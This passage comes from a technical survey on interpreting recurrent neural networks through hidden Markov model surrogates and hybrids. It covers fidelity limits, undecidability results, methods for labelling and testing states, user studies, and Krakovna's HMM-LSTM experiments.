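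| HMM | Distilled from | States | Parameters | Limit in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | TULU2, 7 billion parameters | 32,768 | about 2 billion | 10.4 |
| *Norm-Q* | GPT-2 Large, 774 million parameters | 4,096 | 223 million | 8.3 |
| *Meta-Ctrl* | Llama 3 | 128 | about 16 million | 4.9 |
| *Meta-Ctrl* | gpt-oss | 128 | about 26 million | 4.9 |

Zhang and colleagues call their HMM a "white-box approximation", which is accurate in the sense that software can compute exact probabilities from it, but it is too large for a person to read. Looking at examples of all 32,768 states for one minute each would take 546 hours, and a billion transition probabilities would still be left to examine. A patient reader could get through the 128 states of *Meta-Ctrl*, but each state has a separate probability for every one of 128,000 or 200,000 tokens, and these probabilities make up almost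 all of the parameters.

Success at control is also weak evidence of fidelity. Zhang and colleagues' texts met the requirements every time, but their method guarantees this even with a poor HMM, because it rules out any token that would make the requirement impossible to meet. Yidou-Weng and colleagues compared two surrogates for GPT-2 Large that both met every requirement, although one predicted the language model's text much better than the other.

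The weaker of the two surrogates was a standard HMM, which computed its belief vector from the tokens alone and hardly reacted to context. After "they fired the coach after just one", words such as "season" and "game" should have become more likely, but its predictions were almost the same as with "employee" in place of "coach". The better surrogate used a small trained layer to compute the belief vector from the language model's own internal vector. This lowered perplexity by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. Much of the standard HMM's error therefore came from how it chose among its states, and adding states would not necessarily have fixed it. In the same study, an HMM with 16,384 states and a compressed transition matrix did not do much better than an ordinary 1,024-state HMM that needed about as much computation.

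Distillation can also make a surrogate faithful only to one kind of text. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) took 2,000 openings from a set of mathematics problems and sampled 1,000 continuations of each. It deliberately let the HMM overfit to this material because the HMM then controlled the model better on it. Such a surrogate is of little use for understanding how the same model writes a story, so any fidelity score should come with a description of the text it is based on.

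A practical compromise for interpretation is to fit two hidden Markov models, one with few states and one with many. The analyst interprets the states of the smaller model and measures how much fidelity it loses by comparing the two models' divergences from the network.

### What no algorithm can decide

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that it is impossible in general to prove that a surrogate and its network are equivalent, or to compute the exact distance between them. The results concern probabilistic and weighted automata, but they also apply to HMMs because probabilistic finite automata and HMMs can be converted into each other efficiently.

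The proof uses an alphabet with a single symbol, "a". The automaton has one state, from which it produces another "a" or stops, each with probability one half. The network is a simple RNN with ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network can simulate any computer program in its hidden vector, one step per symbol, if the vector's coordinates can have unlimited precision. Marzouk and de la Higuera make the network output the same probabilities as the automaton while the program runs, and different ones once it halts. The network and the automaton are then equivalent exactly when the program never halts. No algorithm can decide whether every program halts, so no algorithm can decide equivalence. An algorithm also can't compute a distance between the two models, because the distance would be zero exactly when they were equivalent.

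Real networks have limited precision, so each has only finitely many possible hidden vectors and the proof does not strictly apply. But a hidden vector with 100 32-bit coordinates can take about $10^{963}$ values, far too many to check. Even if the strings are limited to a given length, deciding whether the models agree on all of them is EXP-hard for the same class of networks, so no algorithm is fast in every case.

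The comparison is a little easier if both models are consistent, meaning that each model's probabilities for all finite strings sum to one. For this case, Marzouk and de la Higuera ask whether any string's probabilities in the two models differ by more than some number $c$. An algorithm can check strings one by one until it finds such a string, or until the strings it has checked have a total probability of at least $1 - c$ in both models. In the second case, no remaining string can have a probability above $c$ in either model, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than $c$.

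This always gives an answer, but it can take impossibly long. For the 20-dimensional LSTM on Shakespeare, a typical passage of 100 characters has a probability of about $10^{-88}$. The largest difference on any single string is also a poor measure of fidelity for long texts, because every long string has such a small probability in both models that the difference is tiny even if the models have nothing in common.

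With a limit on length, the question is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for many other hard problems. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove this using a PFA that assigns a string of 0s and 1s a higher probability when it satisfies more conditions of a logic puzzle. The network in their proof ignores everything it has read, so finding the string on which the two differ most amounts to finding the one that satisfies the most conditions. Because the network needs no memory, the result extends to LSTMs and to networks with very low precision. The difficulty comes from the automaton, so using a simpler network would not remove it.

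### What sampling can certify

Sampling avoids these obstacles by estimating how often the models differ on strings drawn from a stated source, which is a weaker claim than one covering all strings. For example, if the two models agree on the top symbol at 90% of 10,000 steps, each picked from a different independently drawn string, then Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, places the true rate of agreement between 88.6% and 91.4% with 95% confidence. If the models never disagree in the sample, the true rate of disagreement is below 0.03% with the same confidence. These bounds do not depend on how complicated the network is.

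The steps must be independent. Ten thousand consecutive characters from one passage provide much less information than ten thousand independent steps, because a surrogate that loses track of a quotation may be wrong at many steps in a row.

A single step at which the surrogate gives almost no probability to a likely symbol can dominate the average divergence. To limit this, the analyst can mix the surrogate's predictions with a small uniform component. With 65 characters and a 1% uniform share, the divergence at any step is at most ln 6,500 ≈ 8.8 nats, so a million independent steps determine the average to within about 0.012 nats. The result describes the mixed surrogate, so the analyst should use that version throughout.

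Some extraction methods have comparable guarantees. Marzouk and de la Higuera note that the sampling test of Weiss and colleagues is proven to converge for a relaxed notion of equivalence. The regression method of Okudono and colleagues has no such guarantee. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) derives bounds on the number of samples needed to learn an automaton from a network under two kinds of access to the network.

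Every such guarantee applies only to the distribution the samples were drawn from. If the surrogate and the network disagree on one string in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including one, but a user who writes unusual text may produce such strings much more often. The analyst can search for these cases directly, for example by trying very long quotations or deeply nested brackets. One clear disagreement shows that the two models are not equivalent, though failing to find one is only weak evidence that they are.

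## Working out what each state means

Fitting a hidden Markov model to the network produces states that have numbers but no descriptions. The model can approximate the network well even if nobody knows what its states mean. To explain the network, the analyst has to describe each state in terms of the text the network reads, and then check the description.

### From numbers to descriptions

A good start is to colour a page of text by the most probable state at each character. Long stretches of one colour, or a colour that appears only on brackets, are then easy to see. Characters whose state is uncertain need a paler shade, because otherwise one with state probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 looks the same as one with 0.99 and 0.01.

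The next step is to find the symbols that lead into each state by measuring how much each symbol changes the state's probability. In the two-state HMM from the first section, after one "a", state 1 has a probability of 0.709 at the next step. Reading another "a" raises this to 0.867 and reading "b" lowers it to 0.411, so "a" scores +0.158 and "b" scores −0.298. The analyst averages these changes over every occurrence of each symbol. Counting the characters in a state doesn't find the symbols that lead into it if the state lasts a long time. In a state for quotations, the most common characters would be spaces and "e", as they are everywhere else, while the opening mark would occur once per quotation.

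Existing tools for RNNs produce similar lists. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (2022) highlights the symbols that make a move to each state highly probable. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) groups hidden units with the words they respond to and shows each group as a word cloud. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) lists the words and phrases that often occur in each state.

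The transition matrix shows how long a state lasts and what follows it. The average stay in state $i$ is $1/(1 - T_{ii})$ steps, so the two-state HMM stays in state 1 for 10 steps on average and in state 2 for 5. Dividing the other entries in row $i$ by $1 - T_{ii}$ gives the probability that each other state comes next when the stay ends. In an HMM, the most likely length of a stay is always one step, so the analyst should also measure the actual runs in the coloured text. If nearly all of them are close to 70 characters, the state probably covers one line at a time, which the average alone would not show.

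*Taxi* (2026) reads transitions in this way for AI agents that examine code for vulnerabilities, after sorting their steps into types of behaviour. It highlights transitions that are at least 0.12 more likely for one agent than for the other three, because transitions common to all four reveal little about any one of them. On held-out runs, knowing the current behaviour reduced the uncertainty about the next one from about 4.2 to 3.3 bits. Knowing the behaviour before that removed at most another 0.02 bits, so a diagram of single transitions left out very little. The same check shows whether a surrogate's diagram is missing longer patterns.

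Finally, the analyst can fit a decision tree, which predicts the state through a series of yes-or-no questions about recent characters. It helps to start with only the latest character. If that character predicts the state almost perfectly on held-out text, the state reflects what the network has just read and reveals little about its memory. If even ten characters are not enough, the state may depend on something older, such as an open quotation, and the analyst can add a question about it.

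### What the 2016 colourings show

Krakovna coloured three texts using a hybrid model (described in the next section) with 10 HMM states and a 10-dimensional LSTM. The table combines descriptions from the dissertation and the Krakovna and Doshi-Velez workshop paper.

| Text | HMM states | Clusters of LSTM vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | spaces; the marker for unknown words; some vowels and apostrophes | spaces and some letters; the marker for unknown words and some letters |
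| Shakespeare | spaces; punctuation and ends of words; some vowels | spaces; punctuation except commas; some "y" and "o" letters |
| Linux source code | comments, indentation and capitalised variable names; other spaces; punctuation and brackets | comments and most other spaces; indentation; opening brackets; closing brackets |

The colours in the middle column show the states of an HMM trained on the text alone. Those in the last column show k-means clusters of vectors from an LSTM whose predictions also used the HMM, so the vectors may differ from those of an ordinary LSTM. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez published no colouring for the HMM fitted to LSTM vectors, so their work doesn't show whether its states had readable meanings.

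Krakovna suggests that the LSTM in the hybrid learned less about spaces on the Penn Treebank because the HMM already recognised them. That is possible, but an HMM and k-means would probably group characters differently even if the HMM had no effect on what the LSTM learned. Colouring the clusters of a plain LSTM of the same size would have helped to separate the two explanations, but there is no such picture for the text data.

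The descriptions also cover only three of the ten HMM states for each text, and most of those are recognisable from the latest character. The Linux states are more interesting because separating indentation from other spaces requires some knowledge of earlier characters.

### The decision-tree test

Krakovna also fitted trees that predict the value of each LSTM dimension from the ten most recent characters. On the Penn Treebank, the dimensions of the 10-dimensional hybrid mostly tracked spaces and numbers, and on Linux they mostly tracked comment characters. Many dimensions responded to several unrelated things, such as vowels and numbers. The published example trees are easier to read than the originals because Krakovna replaced very large or unintuitive splits with dots.

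Krakovna hoped the LSTM in a hybrid would need smaller trees, since the HMM did part of the task. The table gives the average tree size.

| Text | LSTM dimensions | Plain LSTM | Hybrid, 10 HMM states | Hybrid, 20 HMM states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 10 | 20.6 | 20.8 | 20.4 |
| Penn Treebank | 20 | 20.3 | 21.0 | 21.1 |
| Shakespeare | 10 | 19.2 | 17.8 | – |
| Shakespeare | 20 | 19.7 | 21.1 | – |
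| Linux | 10 | 17.2 | 18.8 | 19.4 |
| Linux | 20 | 19.2 | 19.7 | 21.0 |

The hybrid's trees were no smaller, and in eight of the ten comparisons they were slightly larger. Krakovna calls the differences insignificant because the averages lie within two standard deviations of each other. This is the wrong test, since the standard deviation measures how much the dimensions vary, not how uncertain their average is. But the conclusion holds for the first row, where the averages differ by 0.2 and each has a standard error of nearly 2.

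A bigger problem is that Krakovna does not report how accurately the trees predicted the dimensions. Programs that fit trees usually stop when further splits improve the fit too little, so a dimension that cannot be predicted from ten characters may get a small tree. Tree size measures simplicity only when the trees are about equally accurate.

Trees become simpler when training rewards simplicity. In *Beyond Sparsity* (2017), Wu, Hughes, Doshi-Velez and colleagues penalised a network according to the average number of questions a tree needs to reproduce its output. They used GRUs to predict which sepsis patients would need mechanical ventilation. The tree for a GRU alone needed 60 questions, and the tree for a GRU combined with an HMM needed 28 for equally good predictions. The count of 28 excludes the work of following the HMM, so it understates the hybrid's complexity. For the GRUs without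 an HMM, the trees agreed with the networks on 81% to 93% of test examples, depending on the task. Unlike Krakovna's trees, these imitate the network's outputs, so they don't show what the hidden vector stores.

### How labels go wrong

The usual way to name a state is to look at the steps where its probability is highest. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this can be very misleading. They looked at the ten sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, a transformer language model. For one neuron, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels fitted neither description. The neurons they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

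People also find patterns very easily. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's vector space. For sentences picked at random, both found a pattern in 14% of the sets, and only one did in another 38%. A state whose ten best examples have something in common may therefore be no more meaningful than an arbitrary direction. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) also warns that showing only the best examples encourages people to assume they are typical. The analyst should draw examples from the whole range of a state's probability and from more than one kind of text.

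Another mistake is to give a mixed state a simple name. One of the HMM states in the Linux colouring covers comments, indentation and capitalised variable names, so calling it "the comment state" would leave out the other two. In a network that detects toxic comments, Wang and colleagues show a state that their tool associates with words such as "stupid" and "idiot". After visits to this state, the network's running prediction was negative 39,948 times and positive 5,046 times. The label "insult" would not explain the 11% of visits with a positive prediction.

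Analysts can also read their own knowledge of the text into the model. For example, an analyst who knows C will see a state that covers comments as evidence that the network recognises comments, even though the state might only follow the asterisks that start each line of many C comments. C also uses asterisks for pointers, so the analyst can check whether the state appears after those asterisks too. In general, a label needs testing on text where it and a simpler explanation predict different states.

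### Testing a label

Before looking at the test text, the analyst should write the label as a rule that another person could apply without seeing the model. Ordinary phrases are often too vague for this. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, point out that "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2000 and 2003. For a quick first check, the analyst can use *LSTMVis* (2016) to select a stretch of text and search for other passages with similar hidden vectors. If the label doesn't fit those passages, it needs changing before the formal test.

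Suppose the label for state 7 is "inside a comment, including the marks that open and close it". On 10,000 held-out characters of source code, the counts are:

| | State 7 most probable | Another state most probable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| inside a comment | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |
| outside a comment | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| total | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |

If the label is treated as a prediction of the state, its precision is the share of comment characters that are in state 7, 720/1,000 = 0.72. Its recall is the share of state 7 characters that are inside comments, 720/900 = 0.80. These two names would swap if the state were treated as a detector of comments, so a report should define them. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × 720/(1,000 + 900) = 0.76. The label and the state also agree on 95.4% of characters, but this figure means little because a label that never applied would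 agree on 91%.

The analyst should then compare the label with broader and narrower ones:

| Label | Characters it covers | Of these, in state 7 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| asterisk at the start of a comment line | 60 | 59 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| inside a comment | 1,000 | 720 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| comment or indentation | 2,500 | 890 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Precision alone would favour the narrowest label, while recall alone would favour the broadest. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, found the same biases when they tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a correct label's cases or doubling their number. Only five measures, including F1 and the correlation between label and activation, reliably gave a lower score in both tests. They also note that people are commonly shown a neuron's strongest examples and asked whether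 the label fits, which measures only recall. Checking a label against coloured text has the same weakness if the analyst looks only at the characters in the state's colour. Correlation has another advantage for an HMM because it can use the state's probability at each step instead of a yes-or-no assignment.

The last row of the table also shows that 170 of the 180 state 7 characters outside comments are indentation. This might suggest a better label, but the analyst would have to score it on fresh text.

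Labels that look convincing often score poorly when tested. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, all taken from the small group that GPT-4 had rated best. On average, the labels had a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 score of 0.56, and GPT-4's ratings did not predict which of them would do well. One neuron labelled "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence but did respond to a sentence about Philadelphia.

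Testing a label on random text can miss errors that involve rare words. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001". Because "2001" is so rare in random text, the error would probably never appear. The analyst can add sentences with "2001" to the test, but should report those results separately because the added sentences change the precision.

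A second person can test all the labels at once by using them to predict the state at, say, 200 marked characters in an uncoloured passage. This exposes labels that overlap, such as "punctuation" and "end of a word". Cohen's kappa is a suitable score because it corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the comment table above, it would be 0.73. The same person should also repeat the test with the labels shuffled among the states, without knowing which set is shuffled. Even a label that passes these tests describes only when the state occurs, not whether the network uses it.

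### Do the states help people?

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez report no user study. The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who built DeepSeer, an interactive tool based on a similar surrogate. They used PCA to reduce the dimension of a GRU's hidden vectors, then grouped the vectors into 40 states with a mixture of Gaussians. This resembles a Gaussian HMM, except that the fit ignores the order of the steps. On three tasks, the surrogate matched the network's predictions on 85% to 99% of test inputs.

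Twenty-eight graduate students took part. Half used DeepSeer and half used LIME, a popular method that fits a simple model around one input to give each word in it a weight. Each student studied a network that either classified Quora questions as sincere or insincere, or sorted news articles by topic. They had 30 minutes to explore the network and 10 minutes to explain five of its mistakes.

| | DeepSeer | LIME |
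|---|---|---|
| correct insights about the network, all participants | 53 | 21 |
| reasonable explanations of the five mistakes, average | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| words wrongly blamed for a mistake, average | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| mental demand, median on a 7-point scale | 5 | 4 |

Some insights depended on following the states through time. One participant noticed that the word "football" moved the network to a state for sport, but "UK" then moved it to a state for world news, where it stayed. None of the LIME users described anything like this. Eleven of the 14 DeepSeer users found the state diagram useful, though four found it at least slightly overwhelming.

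The states may not have caused these large differences. DeepSeer also shows the network's prediction after every word, which comes from the output layer and needs no surrogate. All 14 users found this feature useful, and its median rating was higher than the state diagram's (7 against 6). The scoring may also have favoured DeepSeer, because Wang and colleagues decided which explanations were correct partly by inspecting the network's hidden vectors, which LIME doesn't use. LIME is also designed to explain single predictions, so it was a weak baseline for questions about the whole network.

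Wu and colleagues showed their trees to a clinical expert on sepsis, who found the tree for mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk and some with organ failure a low one. This odd result prompted ideas about what the data might be missing. The expert's feedback covered only a few trees and did not measure understanding.

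A fairer test of surrogate states would give every participant the same interface, including the predictions after each word. Some participants would see the fitted states, and others would see groupings based only on the latest character. All of them would then predict the network's output on new text, so researchers could score their answers without deciding what counts as an insight.

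## Building the hidden Markov model into the network

A surrogate may describe a network well at some steps and badly at others, and the analyst has to find out where it fails. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez also tried a design that avoids this problem. They put an HMM inside the predictor, where it contributes to every prediction, and added a small LSTM to fill the gaps in the HMM's predictions. Because the LSTM only filled gaps, they hoped it could be small enough for a person to interpret its dimensions one by one.

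They call this a hybrid model, but in speech recognition the word already meant a neural network trained to predict the states of an HMM.

### Sequential and joint training

In the sequential version, the analyst first trains an HMM on the text alone, using the sampling loop described earlier. The HMM's forward pass then gives a belief vector $b_t$ for each position in the text. The LSTM reads the same text and produces its hidden vector $h_t$, and the final layer combines the two:

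$$y_t = W_h h_t + W_b b_t$$

The softmax function turns these scores into character probabilities. The matrix $W_b$ has one column for each HMM state and one row for each character. Gradient descent trains the LSTM and the final layer, while the HMM stays fixed.

The final layer uses the HMM's state probabilities but not its predictions. Suppose two HMM states are equally likely, and one assigns probability 0.99 to a space character while the other assigns 0.5. The HMM averages these and predicts a space with probability 0.745. If the final layer gives each state the corresponding log odds, it averages those instead, which yields a probability of 0.91. To see what a state contributes to the hybrid, the analyst therefore has to read its column of $W_b$ rather than its emission probabilities.

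The joint version trains the HMM and the LSTM together by gradient descent. Training can then adjust the HMM's parameters to make its state probabilities more useful to the final layer, so its states may differ from those of an HMM trained on the text alone. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez found this version about ten times slower to train, because gradient descent took longer than the sampler to train the HMM.

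That slowness may be partly due to the software of 2016. *Differentiable Filtering for Learning Hidden Markov Models* (Chen, Chang and Mehta, 2025) writes the forward algorithm as a neural network whose weights become the HMM's probabilities after a softmax. On data generated from an HMM with 64 states and 128 symbols, gradient descent took 20 minutes on a laptop and reached a predictive log-likelihood of −1.57. Baum-Welch took 51 minutes and reached −1.95, though it ran for only 20 rounds and may not have converged. The true HMM scored −1.37. Chen and colleagues did not test the sampler, so their times don't directly contradict the 2016 finding.

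Joint training can also be unstable, which *DRL-STAF* (2026) describes as a frequent problem when deep networks replace the HMM's emission distributions. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez kept a simple HMM, which avoids that source of instability.

### Scores on text

The table gives Krakovna's predictive log-likelihoods on validation text.

| Text | LSTM dimensions | LSTM alone | Sequential, 10 HMM states | Sequential, 20 HMM states | Joint, 10 HMM states |
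|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.25 | −2.35 |
| Linux | 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.07 | −2.18 |
| Linux | 15 | −2.03 | −1.96 | −1.96 | −2.00 |
| Linux | 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −1.85 | −1.90 |
| Shakespeare | 5 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.26 | −2.21 |
| Shakespeare | 10 | −2.23 | −2.19 | −2.16 | −2.12 |
| Shakespeare | 15 | −2.10 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −2.03 |
| Shakespeare | 20 | −2.03 | −2.05 | −2.02 | −1.97 |
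| Penn Treebank | 5 | −2.22 | −2.14 | −2.06 | −2.08 |
| Penn Treebank | 10 | −1.99 | −1.94 | −1.93 | −1.94 |
| Penn Treebank | 15 | −1.82 | −1.81 | −1.80 | – |
| Penn Treebank | 20 | −1.72 | −1.72 | −1.71 | −1.73 |

The HMM helped most when the LSTM was small. On the Linux data, adding a 10-state HMM improved the score by 0.21 nats with 5 LSTM dimensions but by only 0.01 with 20. The LSTMs that people want to explain often have hundreds of dimensions, and an HMM of this size would probably improve their scores very little. Krakovna doesn't report how much the scores vary between training runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

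The joint hybrid was best at every size on Shakespeare, which has one million characters, while the other texts have five million each. With 20 dimensions, the plain LSTM scored −1.83 on the training text and −2.03 on the validation text, while the joint hybrid scored −1.88 and −1.97. The hybrid fitted the training text less closely, but its score dropped less on the validation text. This is consistent with Krakovna's suggestion that joint training suits small datasets, although only one of the three texts was small.

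These comparisons favour the hybrids because they have more parameters than an LSTM of the same size. With $d$ dimensions and $m$ characters, the LSTM has $d(8d+3) + 2dm$ parameters, and an HMM with $n$ states adds $nm$ weights to the final layer. Krakovna reports that the advantage largely disappears when both models have equally many parameters. The closest matches for the sequential version with 20 HMM states are:

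| Text | Hybrid's parameters | Hybrid's score | LSTM's parameters | LSTM's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 4,830 | −2.07 | 4,845 | −2.03 |
| Shakespeare | 2,165 | −2.26 | 2,130 | −2.23 |
| Penn Treebank | 1,715 | −2.06 | 1,830 | −1.99 |

The LSTM is slightly ahead in all three. The hybrid's parameter counts also exclude the HMM's own transition and emission probabilities, which would add about 2,400 parameters on Linux. On Shakespeare, however, the joint hybrid performs about as well as the LSTM. With 5 LSTM dimensions and 10 HMM states, it scored −2.21 with about 2,250 parameters, including the HMM's, while the LSTM scored −2.23 with 2,130.

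### When each part helps

Krakovna also built three synthetic datasets to find out when each part is useful. In all of them, a hidden chain has five states arranged in a line, and at each step it either stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring state. There are seven binary observations. In state 1, each of observations 1 to 3 is on with probability one half and the rest are off. In state 2, the same holds for observations 2 to 4, and so on. The models must predict a separate binary output at each step.

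In one dataset, the output depends only on the hidden state. It is 1 with probability 0.95 in state 3 and 0.12 in the other states. In another, it depends only on observations 3 and 5, and the probability is 0.12, 0.50 or 0.88 when none, one or both of them are on. The last dataset combines the two effects. (These probabilities assume that the formula subtracts its constant of 2. Krakovna's printed version adds it, but that would not produce mostly zeros, as the text describes, or fit the scores.)

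The table gives the validation scores. For comparison, the second column shows the expected score of a model that always predicts the overall frequency of 1s.

| Output depends on | Frequency only | HMM | LSTM | Sequential hybrid | Joint hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden state | −0.63 | −0.47 | −0.51 | −0.48 | −0.50 |
| observations | −0.65 | −0.59 | −0.53 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| both | −0.69 | −0.56 | −0.56 | −0.53 | −0.54 |

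When the output depends on the hidden state, a model has to combine evidence from several steps, as the forward algorithm does. The LSTM could in principle learn the same calculation, but adding dimensions did not improve its score, so it was not limited by its size. When the output depends on the observations, the LSTM and both hybrids reach the best possible score, −0.53. The HMM does worse because it has to predict from its five states, which do not record exactly which observations were on.

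The hybrids beat both the HMM and the LSTM only on the combined dataset. The larger final layer can't explain much of this improvement, since the HMM added only 10 weights to it. But the conditions were favourable, because the data came from an actual hidden Markov chain and the HMM had the correct number of states. Krakovna also chose the strengths of the two effects after finding that other values gave the HMM and the LSTM equal scores. The result shows that a hybrid can combine the advantages of both models, but it doesn't show how often this will happen with real data.

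### Predicting heartbeats

The hybrids did less well on real medical data. The models had to predict heartbeats in recordings from intensive care, which had six signals, such as the electrocardiogram, and 216,000 time steps per patient. For three patients with very uneven heartbeats, Krakovna trained the models on earlier data and tested them on later data from the same patient. In a fourth experiment, the training data came from 15 patients and the test data from five others. The table gives scores for 10 HMM states and 10 LSTM dimensions, with each signal reduced to 0 or 1.

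| Data | HMM | LSTM | Sequential hybrid | Joint hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient 1 | −0.68 | −0.33 | −0.39 | −0.41 |
| patient 2 | −0.58 | −0.27 | −0.29 | −0.30 |
| patient 3 | −0.57 | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| new patients | −0.60 | −0.58 | −0.61 | −0.61 |

On patient 1, the HMM did little better than a coin toss, which would score −0.69. Krakovna suggests that the HMM did poorly because it treats the six signals as independent given the state, although vital signs are often correlated. Across all sizes tested on single patients, the LSTM beat the sequential hybrid in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was patient 3 with 5 dimensions, where the hybrid scored −0.37 and the LSTM −0.42.

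A weak HMM should not make a hybrid worse than an LSTM, because the final layer could give the HMM zero weight. On patient 1, the hybrid was also worse on the training data, scoring −0.34 against the LSTM's −0.29, so gradient descent evidently failed to find weights as good as the LSTM's. On new patients, the problem looks like overfitting. The hybrids with 10 dimensions scored −0.41 and −0.44 in training but −0.61 on the test patients, slightly below the HMM. The hybrids with 5 dimensions scored −0.57 and −0.60.

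How the signals were prepared mattered more than the choice between a hybrid and an LSTM. In their later workshop paper, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez repeated the single-patient test with the original continuous signals. The HMM improved from −0.68 to −0.34 and the hybrid from −0.39 to −0.33, while the 10-dimensional LSTM fell from −0.33 to −0.63. On new patients, all models scored −0.54 with continuous signals. If an HMM alone comes within 0.01 nats of the best score, someone who wants an interpretable model has little reason to add an LSTM.

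### What a hybrid explains

The argument for a hybrid is that the HMM's contribution to each prediction can be calculated exactly, without a surrogate to approximate it. Suppose the only choice is between a space and a letter, and the belief vector is (0.9, 0.1). If state 1 adds 2 to the log odds of a space and state 2 subtracts 3, the HMM contributes 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5. Krakovna also argues that the extra weights in the final layer are easier to interpret than the weight matrices inside an LSTM, which is reasonable if the HMM's states have clear meanings.

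But suppose the LSTM contributes −2.0 at the same step. The log odds are then −0.5, and the probability of a space is 0.38, compared with 0.82 from the HMM's contribution alone. The LSTM has reversed the prediction, and we can't tell why by looking at the HMM. On the Linux data, the best hybrid scored −1.85 and the 20-state HMM alone scored −2.55, so much of the hybrid's accuracy came from the LSTM, which remains opaque.

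The HMM's states also do not describe the LSTM. In the sequential version, the HMM would be identical without the LSTM. In the combined synthetic dataset, Krakovna compared two steps that probably came from different hidden states. The HMM assigned them different states, but k-means put the hybrid's LSTM vectors for both steps in the same cluster. Labelling the LSTM's memory with the HMM's states would have been wrong there. The hope that the LSTM's own dimensions would become simpler also failed, as the decision trees in the previous section showed.

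Even the final layer's division of weight between the HMM and the LSTM is partly arbitrary. If the belief vector and the hidden vector both record spaces, the final layer can shift weight from one to the other with little change in its predictions. To measure how much a trained hybrid relies on the HMM, the analyst can replace $b_t$ with its average at every step and see how far the score falls. Comparing the hybrid with a separately trained LSTM instead tests whether the HMM was needed at all.

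Letting the HMM control the recurrent update ties its states more closely to the network. *Markovian RNN* (Ilhan, Karaahmetoglu and colleagues, 2020) does this for time series whose behaviour changes, such as financial data. The network has a separate set of recurrent weights for each HMM state and uses the belief vector to switch between them. The HMM state then shows which set of weights is updating the hidden vector. But the hidden vector is still continuous, and the HMM state does not show what the vector has stored.

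### Training a network to have discrete states

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, went further and made the hidden vector itself nearly discrete. After each ordinary update, their network compares the result $u_t$ with $k$ learned vectors $s_1, \dots, s_k$, called centroids, and computes a probability for each:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(u_t \cdot s_i / \tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t \cdot s_j / \tau)}$$

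The network can then draw one centroid at random and use it as the next hidden vector. If the hidden vector is the network's only memory, as in a GRU, the network behaves exactly like a PFA with $k$ states. But gradient descent can't train through a random draw, so Wang and Niepert mostly used the weighted average $h_t = \sum_i \alpha_i s_i$ instead.

The average is discrete only when the temperature $\tau$ is low. For example, with two centroids at +1 and −1 on a line and $\tau = 1$, updates of 0.3 and 0.5 give hidden vectors of 0.29 and 0.46, which are still distinct. With $\tau = 0.1$, both updates give almost exactly 1, and the difference is lost.

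The method worked very well on simple languages. Wang and Niepert trained GRUs with 50 centroids on the five Tomita grammars that an ordinary GRU could learn within an hour. In every case, they could read the smallest correct automaton directly from the trained network, which used no more centroids than necessary. The states are built into the network, so they can't be artifacts of a clustering step.

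On harder tasks, accuracy conflicted with discreteness. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* reports error rates for LSTMs on film reviews and on handwritten digits read one pixel at a time. All of these LSTMs have peephole connections, which feed the memory vector into the gates.

| Next hidden vector | Film reviews | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, without centroids | 10.3% | 1.5% |
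| weighted average of centroids | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| most probable centroid only | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| centroid drawn approximately at random | 11.0% | 6.7% |

The weighted average beat the ordinary LSTM, while both discrete versions did worse. The states were only partly interpretable. On film reviews, the words most likely to lead to one centroid included "worst" and "terrible", and those for another included "loved" and "realistic", but those for a third included "not", "or" and "italian".

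An LSTM can also keep information outside the discrete states, because the centroids do not restrict its memory vector. When Wang and Niepert trained such a network on balanced parentheses, it used two main states, for accepting and rejecting, and counted the open parentheses in the memory vector. This helped it generalise. After training on at most 5 levels of nesting, it made errors on 0.1% of test strings with 10 to 20 levels, against 33.4% for an ordinary LSTM. But a diagram of its states would leave out the count, which is the most important part of how it works. GRUs have no separate memory vector, so their states would be a complete description, but the state-regularised GRU had an error rate of 13.6% on the digits.

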